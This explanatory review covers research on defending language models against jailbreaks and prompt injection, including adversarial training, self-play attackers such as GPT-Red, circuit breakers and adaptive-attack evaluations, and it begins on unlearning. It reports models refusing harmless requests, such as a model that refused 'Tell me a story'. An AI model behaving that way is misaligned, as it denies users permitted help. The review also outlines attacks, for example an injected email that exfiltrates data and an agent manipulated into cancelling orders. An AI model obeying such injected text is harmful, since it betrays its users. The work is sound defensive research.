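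For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues developed a training method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which generates attacks with the automated search GCG. GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion weights. Training used eight attacks at each of 500 steps, so starting every attack from scratch would have taken more than 1,300 hours on one processor. The researchers instead kept a pool of 180 attacks. At each step they drew eight, improved them briefly against the current model and trained on the results. They occasionally restarted a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The run took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours.

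The loss for each attack prompt *x* is

*L* = −log(1 − *p*(*t*|*x*)) − log *p*(refusal|*x*),

where *t* is the harmful text that the attack tries to draw out. The first term makes that text less likely, and the second makes a fixed refusal more likely. A third term, ordinary training on harmless conversations, preserves the model's usefulness. DOOR has a similar push and pull, but R2D2 applies it to prompts that keep changing as the model improves.

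Mazeika and colleagues used R2D2 to train Mistral 7B. GCG then succeeded in 5.9% of attempts, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B. But both Llama models had lower average attack success rates than the R2D2 model across all the attacks in the benchmark. The R2D2 model resisted every attack better than Zephyr 7B, a similar model without this training. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which a language model writes the prompts. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train against several kinds of attack.

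The GCG search made little progress against the trained model, either because few weaknesses of this kind remained or because training had hidden them from this particular search. Some early defences for image classifiers looked strong because they hid weaknesses from existing attacks, and they failed when researchers designed better attacks.

The R2D2 model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model. The loss is modest, but MT-Bench isn't designed to measure over-refusal.

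### Attackers and defenders that learn together

R2D2's attacker is a fixed procedure that doesn't improve during training. In self-play, the attacker is a language model that learns alongside the defender, so each gives the other harder examples to train on. Both can also earn reward without improving, the attacker by repeating one attack that works and the defender by refusing everything.

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, tried to close off both shortcuts. They trained three copies of an open model, Qwen3, in turn: an attacker that disguises harmful requests, a defender that answers them, and an evaluator that judges the answers. The attacker began with 200 requests from HarmBench and examples of nine kinds of disguise. Its reward is

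success against several models + a bonus for keeping the request's meaning − a penalty for repetition.

The bonus stops the attacker from swapping the request for an easier one. The researchers calculate the penalty by comparing each successful prompt with earlier successes, both in wording and in meaning. If the similarity is *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty before weighting is *e*ᵏˢ − 1, where *k* = log(11/6). This comes to 0.35 for a similarity of 0.5 and 0.83 for an exact repeat, so the penalty is disproportionately larger for close copies.

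Tan and colleagues also trained attackers without the penalty, without the learning defender and evaluator, or without either. The last two columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attacker's training | Variety of attacks (0 to 1) | Against Nemotron Nano 8B | Against Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.588 | 85.4 | 6.6 |
| No repetition penalty | 0.514 | 90.9 | 6.0 |
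| No learning opponents | 0.156 | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2 | 0.2 |

Without the penalty or opponents that kept learning, the attacker converged on almost a single template, which nearly always worked on the weaker model and hardly ever on Llama. A high success rate against one model can therefore be a sign of a poor attacker. Opponents that kept learning increased variety more than the penalty did, presumably because the defender learned to resist each trick in turn.

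The defender receives a reward of −1 for a harmful answer, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for an answer that is both safe and helpful, so a model that refuses everything scores 0. But these rewards also require rather little caution. If a helpful answer has a probability *q* of being safe, attempting it gives an average reward of *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1, which is better than refusing whenever *q* is above one half. With a reward of −9 for harmful answers, *q* would have to be above 0.9.

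After ten rounds, the share of harmful answers from the largest defender, with 14 billion weights, fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench. Its scores for reasoning, coding and following instructions barely changed. The attacker had not written the benchmark prompts, so the defender's improvement extended beyond the attacks it was trained on. However, the benchmark prompts are fixed, and the researchers did not measure refusals of harmless requests.

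Self-play also depends on how accurate the evaluator is. Tan and colleagues trained theirs on labels chosen by a vote among several other models. The largest version eventually classified 98.2% of test answers correctly as harmful, refusing or helpful, but the smallest classified only 56.2% correctly. An evaluator this inaccurate can reward both players for the wrong thing.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has used self-play on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data that a model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a file. The user is often the victim. For example, a user might ask for a summary of their emails, one of which contains an instruction to send their private data elsewhere. OpenAI also uses the term for a user's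 attempt to override the developer's instructions, which it calls a direct injection.

The right response is to ignore the planted instruction and complete the original task, so the rewards are simpler than for harmful requests. GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack achieves its goal without breaking the rules on what a real attacker could control. The defender earns a reward only if it both resists the attack and completes the original task, so it gets nothing for refusing the task.

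Wallace and colleagues scaled up the effort GPT-Red puts into each attack, the range of situations it trains on and the computing power used to train it. GPT-Red can send a draft attack to the defender, see what happens and revise it. In a test with a simpler attacker, this worked better than the same number of independent attempts. To widen the range of situations, the researchers turned OpenAI's existing training tasks, including web browsing, email and programming, into settings for attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did on the reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models, which made this the largest safety training run that any developer had described publicly.

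In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often used a narrow set of tactics. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders with different strengths, so that it had to probe each one for its particular weakness. Many attacks that had worked on one of nine defenders failed when tried on the other eight. Defenders improved faster and became more robust when they trained against a learning attacker than against a fixed one.

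OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares the finished attacker with human red-teamers in a recreated public competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and people did so in 13%. None of the scenarios were in its training. Much of the advantage may come from being able to test drafts on the defender, because GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it could not test drafts and much better when it could. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

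GPT-Red also attacked a working product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, but it uses GPT-Red's attacks to train the models it does release. Wallace and colleagues say that earlier versions of GPT-Red have contributed to every production model since GPT-5.2, although the announcement gives GPT-5.3 as the starting point. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. One class of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6.

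GPT-5.6 did less well on attacks further from its training. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out some sets of tasks and all of agentic programming, in which a model works on software with little supervision. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these tests. The held-out attacks were unusually strong, and scoring errors made 100% impossible on some tests, but the failure rate was still far above the earlier 0.05%.

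None of this is direct evidence about refusing harmful requests. GPT-Red did train on some ordinary jailbreaks, with a judge scoring how close each answer came to the most harmful one possible. The attacker tried to raise that score, and the defender tried to lower it by refusing or giving a safe completion. OpenAI rejected attacks that already contained the harmful material and only asked for something like a translation. It also rejected attacks that didn't look like a plausible conversation, which may have excluded the strange strings that searches like GCG produce. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on ordinary jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks than on prompt injection.

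### GPT-6 Astra and unseen attacks

OpenAI used new training techniques to make GPT-6 Astra resist jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card also gives results for other subjects. The table shows the percentage of attack prompts that each model refused without the public product's classifiers and other safeguards.

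| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 |
| Cyber | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 |

The comparison exaggerates the improvement. Attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the older models were bound to score badly. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra gets to "move last", whereas in the min-max problem the attacker moves last.

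Astra's own scores are more informative, because half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. The published scores combine the two halves, but we can still work out a minimum for the unfamiliar half. Astra failed on 8.5% of the cyber prompts, so even if every failure was in the unfamiliar half, it refused about 83% of those prompts. By the same reasoning, it refused at least 96% of the unfamiliar prompts on severe biological risks. So the training carried over to another attacker's prompts, although both attackers were targeting older OpenAI models and may have found similar weaknesses.

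A fixed set of prompts also can't test how Astra responds to an attacker who reads its answers and tries something else. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested closed frontier models for Cisco and found that the models ranked differently under single-turn and multi-turn attacks. OpenAI therefore also used attackers that adapt over several turns. For a budget of *n* attempts, it counted Astra as successful only if the model gave no unsafe help in any of them.

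This is a demanding standard. If a model resisted 98% of attempts and the attempts were independent, it would resist all of 10 attempts 82% of the time, all of 50 attempts 36% of the time and all of 100 attempts 13% of the time. Real attackers can do better because they learn from their failures.

OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test, and considers this promising evidence of generalisation because the attackers were quite different from those used in training. This test is the closest of the jailbreak tests to the min-max problem, because the attacker responds to Astra itself. But the LessWrong commentary points out that Astra's worst-case score is still far from 100%, and concludes that a determined attacker will succeed if the model is the only defence.

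The prompt injection results cover both OpenAI's own attacks and attacks from outside the company. The share of GPT-Red's hidden injections that succeeded fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold improvement. The security company Gray Swan tested both models on 1,810 attacks from its own public competitions. On those attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, roughly threefold.

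The different ways of counting don't explain the gap. If the 15 attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would imply success rates per attempt of about 2.1% and 0.6%, still less than a fourfold improvement. The version of Astra that Gray Swan tested also had safeguards switched on. Training against GPT-Red thus seems to protect a model against other people's attacks, but much less than against GPT-Red's. According to the LessWrong commentary, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 resisted prompt injection about ten times better than Astra did.

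Astra refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but it refused more harmless biology prompts (2.2% compared with 1.1%). Unsafe answers to the most dangerous biology prompts fell from 5.7% to 0.2%. The smaller GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of the cyber attacks, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse. A model that resists jailbreaks doesn't necessarily give better answers to ordinary requests. On a test of real chat conversations about cybersecurity, Astra's safety score was 97.0%, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 98.3%.

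OpenAI continued to search for jailbreaks before releasing Astra, this time with the model's safeguards switched on. Known jailbreaks no longer worked well enough to produce a working exploit on OpenAI's benchmark, but automated searches found new ones that got Astra to help develop exploits. The searchers had an advantage over outsiders because they could read Astra's chain of thought and the safeguards' internal policies. OpenAI added protections against the jailbreaks they found. It still expects any model of this kind to have some jailbreaks that work for many different harmful requests, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

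## Adversarial training inside the model

R2D2 is slow because it searches for attacks in text. Researchers can search with far less computation by changing the numbers that represent the text inside the model, rather than the text itself.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and computes its activations from the embeddings, layer by layer. Embeddings and activations can change by any amount, so the gradient shows how to adjust all their numbers at once, as it does for the pixels of an image. A few small steps are usually enough to make a harmful answer much more likely.

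A perturbation inside the model may not correspond to any text that a user could type. Training on it can still be useful, because a model that refuses under the worst perturbation within a certain distance of a request should also refuse under milder ones. Training on one perturbation can therefore protect against many prompts, provided that real jailbreaks change the model's internal values in similar ways.

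### Perturbing the embeddings

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT). Each training example consists of a harmful prompt *x*, a refusal *y*⁺ and a harmful answer *y*⁻.

1. The inner step looks for a perturbation δ of the prompt's embeddings that makes *y*⁻ as likely as possible. It repeats the update δ ← δ + α × sign(∇ log π(*y*⁻|*x* + δ)) ten times, where α is the step size.
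2. A size limit keeps the attack close to the original request. No token's embedding may move further than ε, which the researchers set at 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding.
3. The outer step adjusts the weights to minimise the loss below, averaged over the training data.

*L* = −log π(*y*⁺|*x* + δ) + log π(*y*⁻|*x* + δ) − log π(*y*ᵘ|*x*ᵘ)

As in R2D2, the first term makes the refusal more likely, the second makes the harmful answer less likely, and the last keeps the model useful by training it on helpful conversations (*x*ᵘ, *y*ᵘ). The second term could fall without limit, so Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs to stop training from pushing it too far.

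They also developed a version called CAPO, which needs no helpful conversations. Like DPO, it measures how far the gap between the two answers has grown relative to the reference model:

*h* = log(π(*y*⁺|*x* + δ)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x* + δ)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)).

Only the model being trained receives the perturbed prompt. The loss, (*h* − 1/(2β))², comes from IPO, so widening the gap *h* beyond the target of 1/(2β) does not reduce it. With β = 0.25, for example, the target is 2.

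Finding one attack took 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, and a whole training run took about 1/300 of the computation. The researchers tested five small models on 40 HarmBench behaviours. PAIR succeeded on 10% of the behaviours against a CAT-trained Zephyr and on 40% against the R2D2 model. PAIR often succeeded against CAT-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Phi-3-Mini, but every attack the researchers tried failed against a CAPO-trained Phi-3-Mini.

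Training on embeddings therefore carried over to attacks written in words. The perturbations seem to be responsible, because Gemma gained no robustness when the researchers used the CAPO loss without them. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between Gemma's losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, but this is weak evidence, because their *p*-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size gives with only four models.

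The training data caused a different problem. HarmBench's requests are mostly blunt commands, and the R2D2 model learned to refuse commands in general. It refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely, and politeness had the same effect on its responses to harmful requests. Xhonneux and colleagues saw this in their own models too, though those trained with CAT and CAPO refused far fewer harmless commands than R2D2 did. Standard multiple-choice tests can miss the problem because they usually don't use the chat format that triggers the refusals.

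### Perturbing deeper layers

Embeddings represent individual tokens, whereas deeper activations represent more abstract features of a prompt. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, suggested that attacks on these activations might get closer to whatever produces the harmful behaviour. If *f* is the part of the model that turns a prompt into activations and *g* is the part that turns activations into an answer, the inner step looks for

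the δ that minimises −log *g*(*y*⁻ | *f*(*x*) + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner step uses projected gradient descent, which shrinks the perturbation δ back to the limit whenever an update takes it past. The researchers attacked four evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate limit for each, and changed only the activations at the prompt's tokens. The outer step trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation and makes the harmful answer less likely. To preserve usefulness, they either added ordinary conversations to the training data or penalised the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on such conversations. The penalty generally worked better.

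The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three training runs. The attack figures are the percentage of attacks that an automated judge counted as successful. The last column combines latent and embedding perturbations.

| | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
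| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

Refusal training without perturbations made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, whereas training with them improved its resistance to every attack. The model lost little knowledge and still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks the judge counted as successes had actually failed, so the true success rates may be even lower. They still found ways to jailbreak the model by hand.

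Training with the perturbations took nine times as much compute as plain refusal training. On Llama 2, the method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. The practical saving is therefore still large, but smaller than the pass counts suggest.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, also work on activations, but they don't search for attacks. Their main method, representation rerouting, disrupts the activations that accompany harmful text, so that the model breaks off into a refusal or nonsense. It uses one set of harmful texts and another of harmless ones. Let *a*₀ be the activations of the frozen original model and *a* those of the model in training. For a harmful text *s* and a harmless text *r*, the loss is

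*L* = *c*₁ × max(0, cos(*a*₀(*s*), *a*(*s*))) + *c*₂ × ‖*a*₀(*r*) − *a*(*r*)‖.

The cosine measures whether two sets of activations point the same way. It is 1 at the start, when the two models are identical, and 0 when the activations are at right angles. For instance, if the original activations for a harmful text were (3, 4), moving them to (4, −3) would bring the cosine to 0. Because of the maximum, turning them past that point does not reduce the first term further. The second term penalises any movement on harmless texts. During training, *c*₁ falls by half and *c*₂ rises from zero to the same value, so the emphasis shifts from disrupting activations on harmful texts towards preserving those on harmless ones.

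This isn't adversarial training in the strict sense, because it has no inner maximisation, the step that searches for inputs that defeat the current model. The harmful texts are fixed. Zou and colleagues consider this an advantage. A developer who trains against attacks has to anticipate them, but a harmful answer should produce similar activations whatever prompt led to it. The developer still has to anticipate the harms, and in Zou and colleagues' experiments, training on one category of harm protected best against closely related ones.

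On HarmBench, circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B, and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B. These averages cover nine kinds of attack as well as harmful requests made without an attack. The R2D2 version of Mistral averaged 31.7%, although it did slightly better than the circuit-breaker version against GCG, the attack used in its training. Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other controls on activations, averaged 0.8%.

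Conversation scores barely changed, but refusals of harmless requests from real conversations rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. Zou and colleagues included XSTest among the harmless training texts, so that test could not fairly measure over-refusal. Their 3.3% figure for prefilling attacks on Llama 3 also looks optimistic compared with the 33.8% in the DOOR experiments.

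### A theory of embedding attacks

None of this explains why practice against embedding attacks, which no user can carry out by typing, should protect a model from prompts. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove a result for a much simpler system. A linear transformer sees *N* example points with their answers and has to predict the answer for a new point. An attacker can move *M* of the example points by up to ρ each, which plays the part of a jailbreak. Training instead perturbs the embeddings of the points, by up to ε. Under their assumptions, the error under attack is at most of the order of

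(1 + *M*ρ²/*N*²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σₘᵢₙ⁴ + ε⁴), plus a constant.

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions, and σₘᵢₙ is the smallest. Larger perturbations in training lower the bound by increasing the denominator, while uneven stretching raises it. With ε = 1, the fraction is 1 if both singular values are 1, but about 15 if they are 2 and 0.5.

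This is suggestive but not conclusive for language models. The error may not fall when its upper bound does, the singular values may change with ε, and linear regression is very different from recognising a disguised request.

Fu and Wang used the result to design ER-CAT, which adds the penalty β × Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)² to CAT's loss to pull the singular values σᵢ towards their mean, σ̄. They tested it on six models with 100 harmful requests and five attempts at each. The table shows how often a judge preferred each model's ordinary answers to those of an older OpenAI model, and the percentage of PAIR attempts that succeeded.

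| Model | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 13.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

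Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness. That seems right for Vicuna and Llama 2, where a large gain in one came with a smaller loss in the other. But none of the six models improved on both. Two became more useful but easier to jailbreak with PAIR, and the other four became less useful but harder to jailbreak. The GCG results follow the same pattern.

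It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed. ER-CAT weighted the adversarial part of the loss at 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT, and that change alone could make a model more useful and less robust. Varying β between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect, and Fu and Wang don't report a run with the lower weight and no penalty.

The more important finding may be that every one of these models gave noticeably worse answers after CAT, even though most took only about 15 minutes to train.

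### Concentrating on the hardest examples

CAT and CAPO minimise the average loss, so a few attacks that still work can disappear among many that fail. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, propose WARDEN, which gives the successful attacks more weight. Instead of the average over the training examples, it minimises the worst average that anyone could get by reweighting them, as long as the new weights stay within a KL divergence *r* of equal weights. This is equivalent to minimising

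λ*r* + τ log( average of exp(*L*ᵢ/τ) ), where τ = λ + κ.

*L*ᵢ is the loss on example *i*, and κ is a small constant for stability. The program can recalculate the best λ at every step. Each example's weight is then proportional to exp(*L*ᵢ/τ). If three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 4, the hardest gets 91% of the weight when τ = 1 and 40% when τ = 10.

WARDEN leaves the attacks unchanged, so it adds little computation to training. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 40 HarmBench requests, both in plain form and with human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. For Mistral 7B trained with CAPO, the average attack success rate fell from 44.1% to 20.6%, while the share of 40 simple harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 95%. For Zephyr, the attack success rate fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%, which counts against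 the method even though the model is safer.

The results depend heavily on the strength of the reweighting. When Zhang and colleagues kept λ fixed at 5, attacks on Mistral succeeded 53.6% of the time, more often than with no reweighting. They also acknowledge that giving extra weight to the hardest attacks in training doesn't guarantee protection against different ones.

Their usefulness tests may also be too easy. After ordinary CAT, their Mistral model still answered every harmless request and lost less than a point on MMLU, but Fu and Wang found that CAT ruined the quality of answers from another version of Mistral. The training settings differed, but a model that can still answer simple requests and multiple-choice questions may have become a poor assistant.

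### More varied perturbations

Reweighting can't help with failures that the inner step never produces. Latent adversarial training usually looks for one perturbation that leads to one prewritten harmful answer, but real jailbreaks can produce direct compliance, role-play, code or answers in another language. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, call this narrowness the main limitation of earlier methods. Their inner step has no target answer and looks for many different perturbations at once:

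1. It adds each of *K* directions *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ in turn to the activations at an early layer.
2. For each direction, it measures the resulting change at a deeper layer, averaged over a batch of harmful prompts, and calls this *c*ₖ.
3. It adjusts the directions to maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix *C* = [*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ], which is the sum of the matrix's singular values.

The nuclear norm grows when the changes are large and when they point in different directions. Two changes of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 2 if they are at right angles but only about 1.41 if they are identical. Because *c*ₖ is an average, a direction must also change the model's activations in a similar way for many prompts to score well.

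The outer step trains the model to refuse harmful prompts under all the perturbations. A KL penalty keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's, even when the perturbations are applied. The table compares the method with the targeted training of Sheshadri and colleagues. The first three columns of figures show the average StrongREJECT score, scaled here from 0 to 100, across seven kinds of jailbreak. The remaining columns show the percentage of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model refused.

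| Model | Harm, original | Harm, targeted | Harm, target-free | Over-refusal, original | Over-refusal, targeted | Over-refusal, target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 21.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 10.0 | 38.4 | 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

The largest difference was on an attack that disguises requests as code. On Qwen, targeted training lowered the attack's score only from 23.3 to 19.9, while target-free training lowered it to 6.3. This supports the idea that the earlier perturbations were too narrow. In another experiment on Qwen, training with the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training with all 512, so the variety of directions seems to matter more than their number.

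Over-refusal still roughly doubled for Qwen and Llama 3 and more than tripled for Mistral. These figures may understate over-refusal, since Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 other OR-Bench prompts. Using 64 directions is better than using one, but they are still simple additions to the activations, and Chen and colleagues recognise that such additions can explore only part of what a jailbreak might do.

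The experiments with all of these methods used open models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the computing power to try models with 70 billion or more, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to much larger models. The adversarial training with GPT-Red that OpenAI has described for its production models uses written attacks.

### When attackers adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks used reinforcement learning, automated search, gradients and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

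| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Further training | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| Further training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Further training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
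| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the tests differ and most of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. For circuit breakers, 100% of HarmBench attacks succeeded, whereas in Zou and colleagues' own tests on Llama 3, no attack written in words had succeeded more than 7.5% of the time. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, so the results show that these defences can fail, but not how easily an ordinary attacker could defeat them.

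Circuit breakers had already failed a test against attackers who have the model's weights. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to an embedding attack and reached a 100% success rate, compared with 9.6% for Llama 3 and 15.7% for Mistral in the original evaluation. Schwinn, who had helped develop CAT, cautions that embedding attacks may not reflect the attacks that most deployed models face. However, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run them.

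Nasr and colleagues argue that training against a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise. They say that only methods that search for attacks during training have produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack searched for. Their evidence for this comes from image models. CAT and latent adversarial training search for attacks during training, but neither was among the 12 defences tested. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect them to do better, but it doesn't show that they would.

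A test of latent adversarial training against human attackers was less encouraging. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red-teamers attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. The defences were latent adversarial training, circuit breakers, Cygnet and DeRTa, which trains a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer. The red-teamers had only a chat window and up to 30 minutes per attempt, and up to three of them tried each of 240 HarmBench behaviours.

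On the three defences with open weights, people elicited a share of behaviours 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the share elicited by at least one of six automated attacks. Successful human attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and about 92% of them needed more than one turn. All the automated attacks used a single turn, so part of the gap may reflect the longer conversations rather than human skill. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly. But real users can also send more than one message, and Zou and colleagues had designed circuit breakers for single-turn conversations.

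Cygnet's results fell furthest from those reported earlier. People broke it on 70.4% of the behaviours, whereas its developers had reported 0% for every attack written in words, so automated tests had understated the risk. Cygnet had also resisted automated attacks better than ordinary circuit breakers, but people succeeded against it more often.

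## How unlearning of harmful knowledge works

Most of the methods described so far train the model not to reveal dangerous knowledge but leave that knowledge in place, so a successful jailbreak can still extract it. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself, so that an attacker who gets past the model's refusals still can't obtain it.

Researchers first developed unlearning for privacy. European and Californian laws give people a right to have their data deleted, and a model may have memorised some of it. For privacy, the goal is exactly defined: the model should behave as if it had never trained on the forget set, the records to be removed. Retraining from scratch without those records would achieve this but usually costs too much, so developers use unlearning methods to try to approximate the result.

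Knowledge that could help someone build a weapon is scattered across papers, textbooks and forums, and nobody can list every passage that contributes to it. Developers therefore pick sample texts, called the forget set, and hope that unlearning them also removes the rest of the subject. They also pick a retain set of texts on which the model should stay unchanged. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) think that for copyright purposes it is enough if a model stops reproducing the protected text, but that hazardous knowledge has to be removed from the model. None of the methods they reviewed produced the equivalent of a model retrained without the unwanted data.

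### Running training backwards

Ordinary training raises the probability of the training text, so the obvious way to undo it is to lower that probability. This is gradient ascent, which minimises

*L* = average of log π(*y*|*x*) over the forget set,

where *y* is the unwanted answer to the prompt *x*.

This loss has no lower limit. Halving the answer's probability lowers the loss by 0.69, whether the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or from two in a million to one in a million. Training therefore keeps changing the weights just as strongly after the model has stopped giving the answer, and this affects everything else that depends on those weights. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. In their experiments, the model's usefulness quickly dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish. Stopping early can help, but they found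 no reliable way to tell when to stop.

Their alternative is negative preference optimisation (NPO), which also supplies the second term of DOOR's loss. It takes the DPO loss and removes the preferred answer:

*L* = −(2/β) log σ(−β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*))).

As before, π₀ is the reference model. The loss can't fall below zero. Each training step is the same as in gradient ascent, but multiplied by

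*w* = 2πᵝ / (πᵝ + π₀ᵝ).

This weight starts at 1. With β = 0.1, it is 0.54 once the answer's log-probability has fallen by 10, and 0.013 once it has fallen by 50. According to the DOOR paper, the shrinking weight is a flaw in DPO because the model stops learning to refuse. NPO doesn't train the model to refuse, and the shrinking weight protects the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

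They tested both methods on TOFU, a privacy benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. They trained a version of Llama 2 on all the authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. Because the authors are invented, they could also train a comparison model without any data on the authors to be forgotten. When the target was a tenth of the authors, only NPO combined with training on the retain set produced a model that stayed useful and passed a statistical test of similarity to the comparison model. The test found no clear difference between the two models, which is weaker than showing that they are the same.

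Another approach was to train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the authors it was meant to forget. It then gave the same answer to questions about common knowledge. Zhang and colleagues point out that such answers may be tolerable if the only aim is to block unwanted output, but they poorly match those of a model that never saw the data.

### A test for hazardous knowledge

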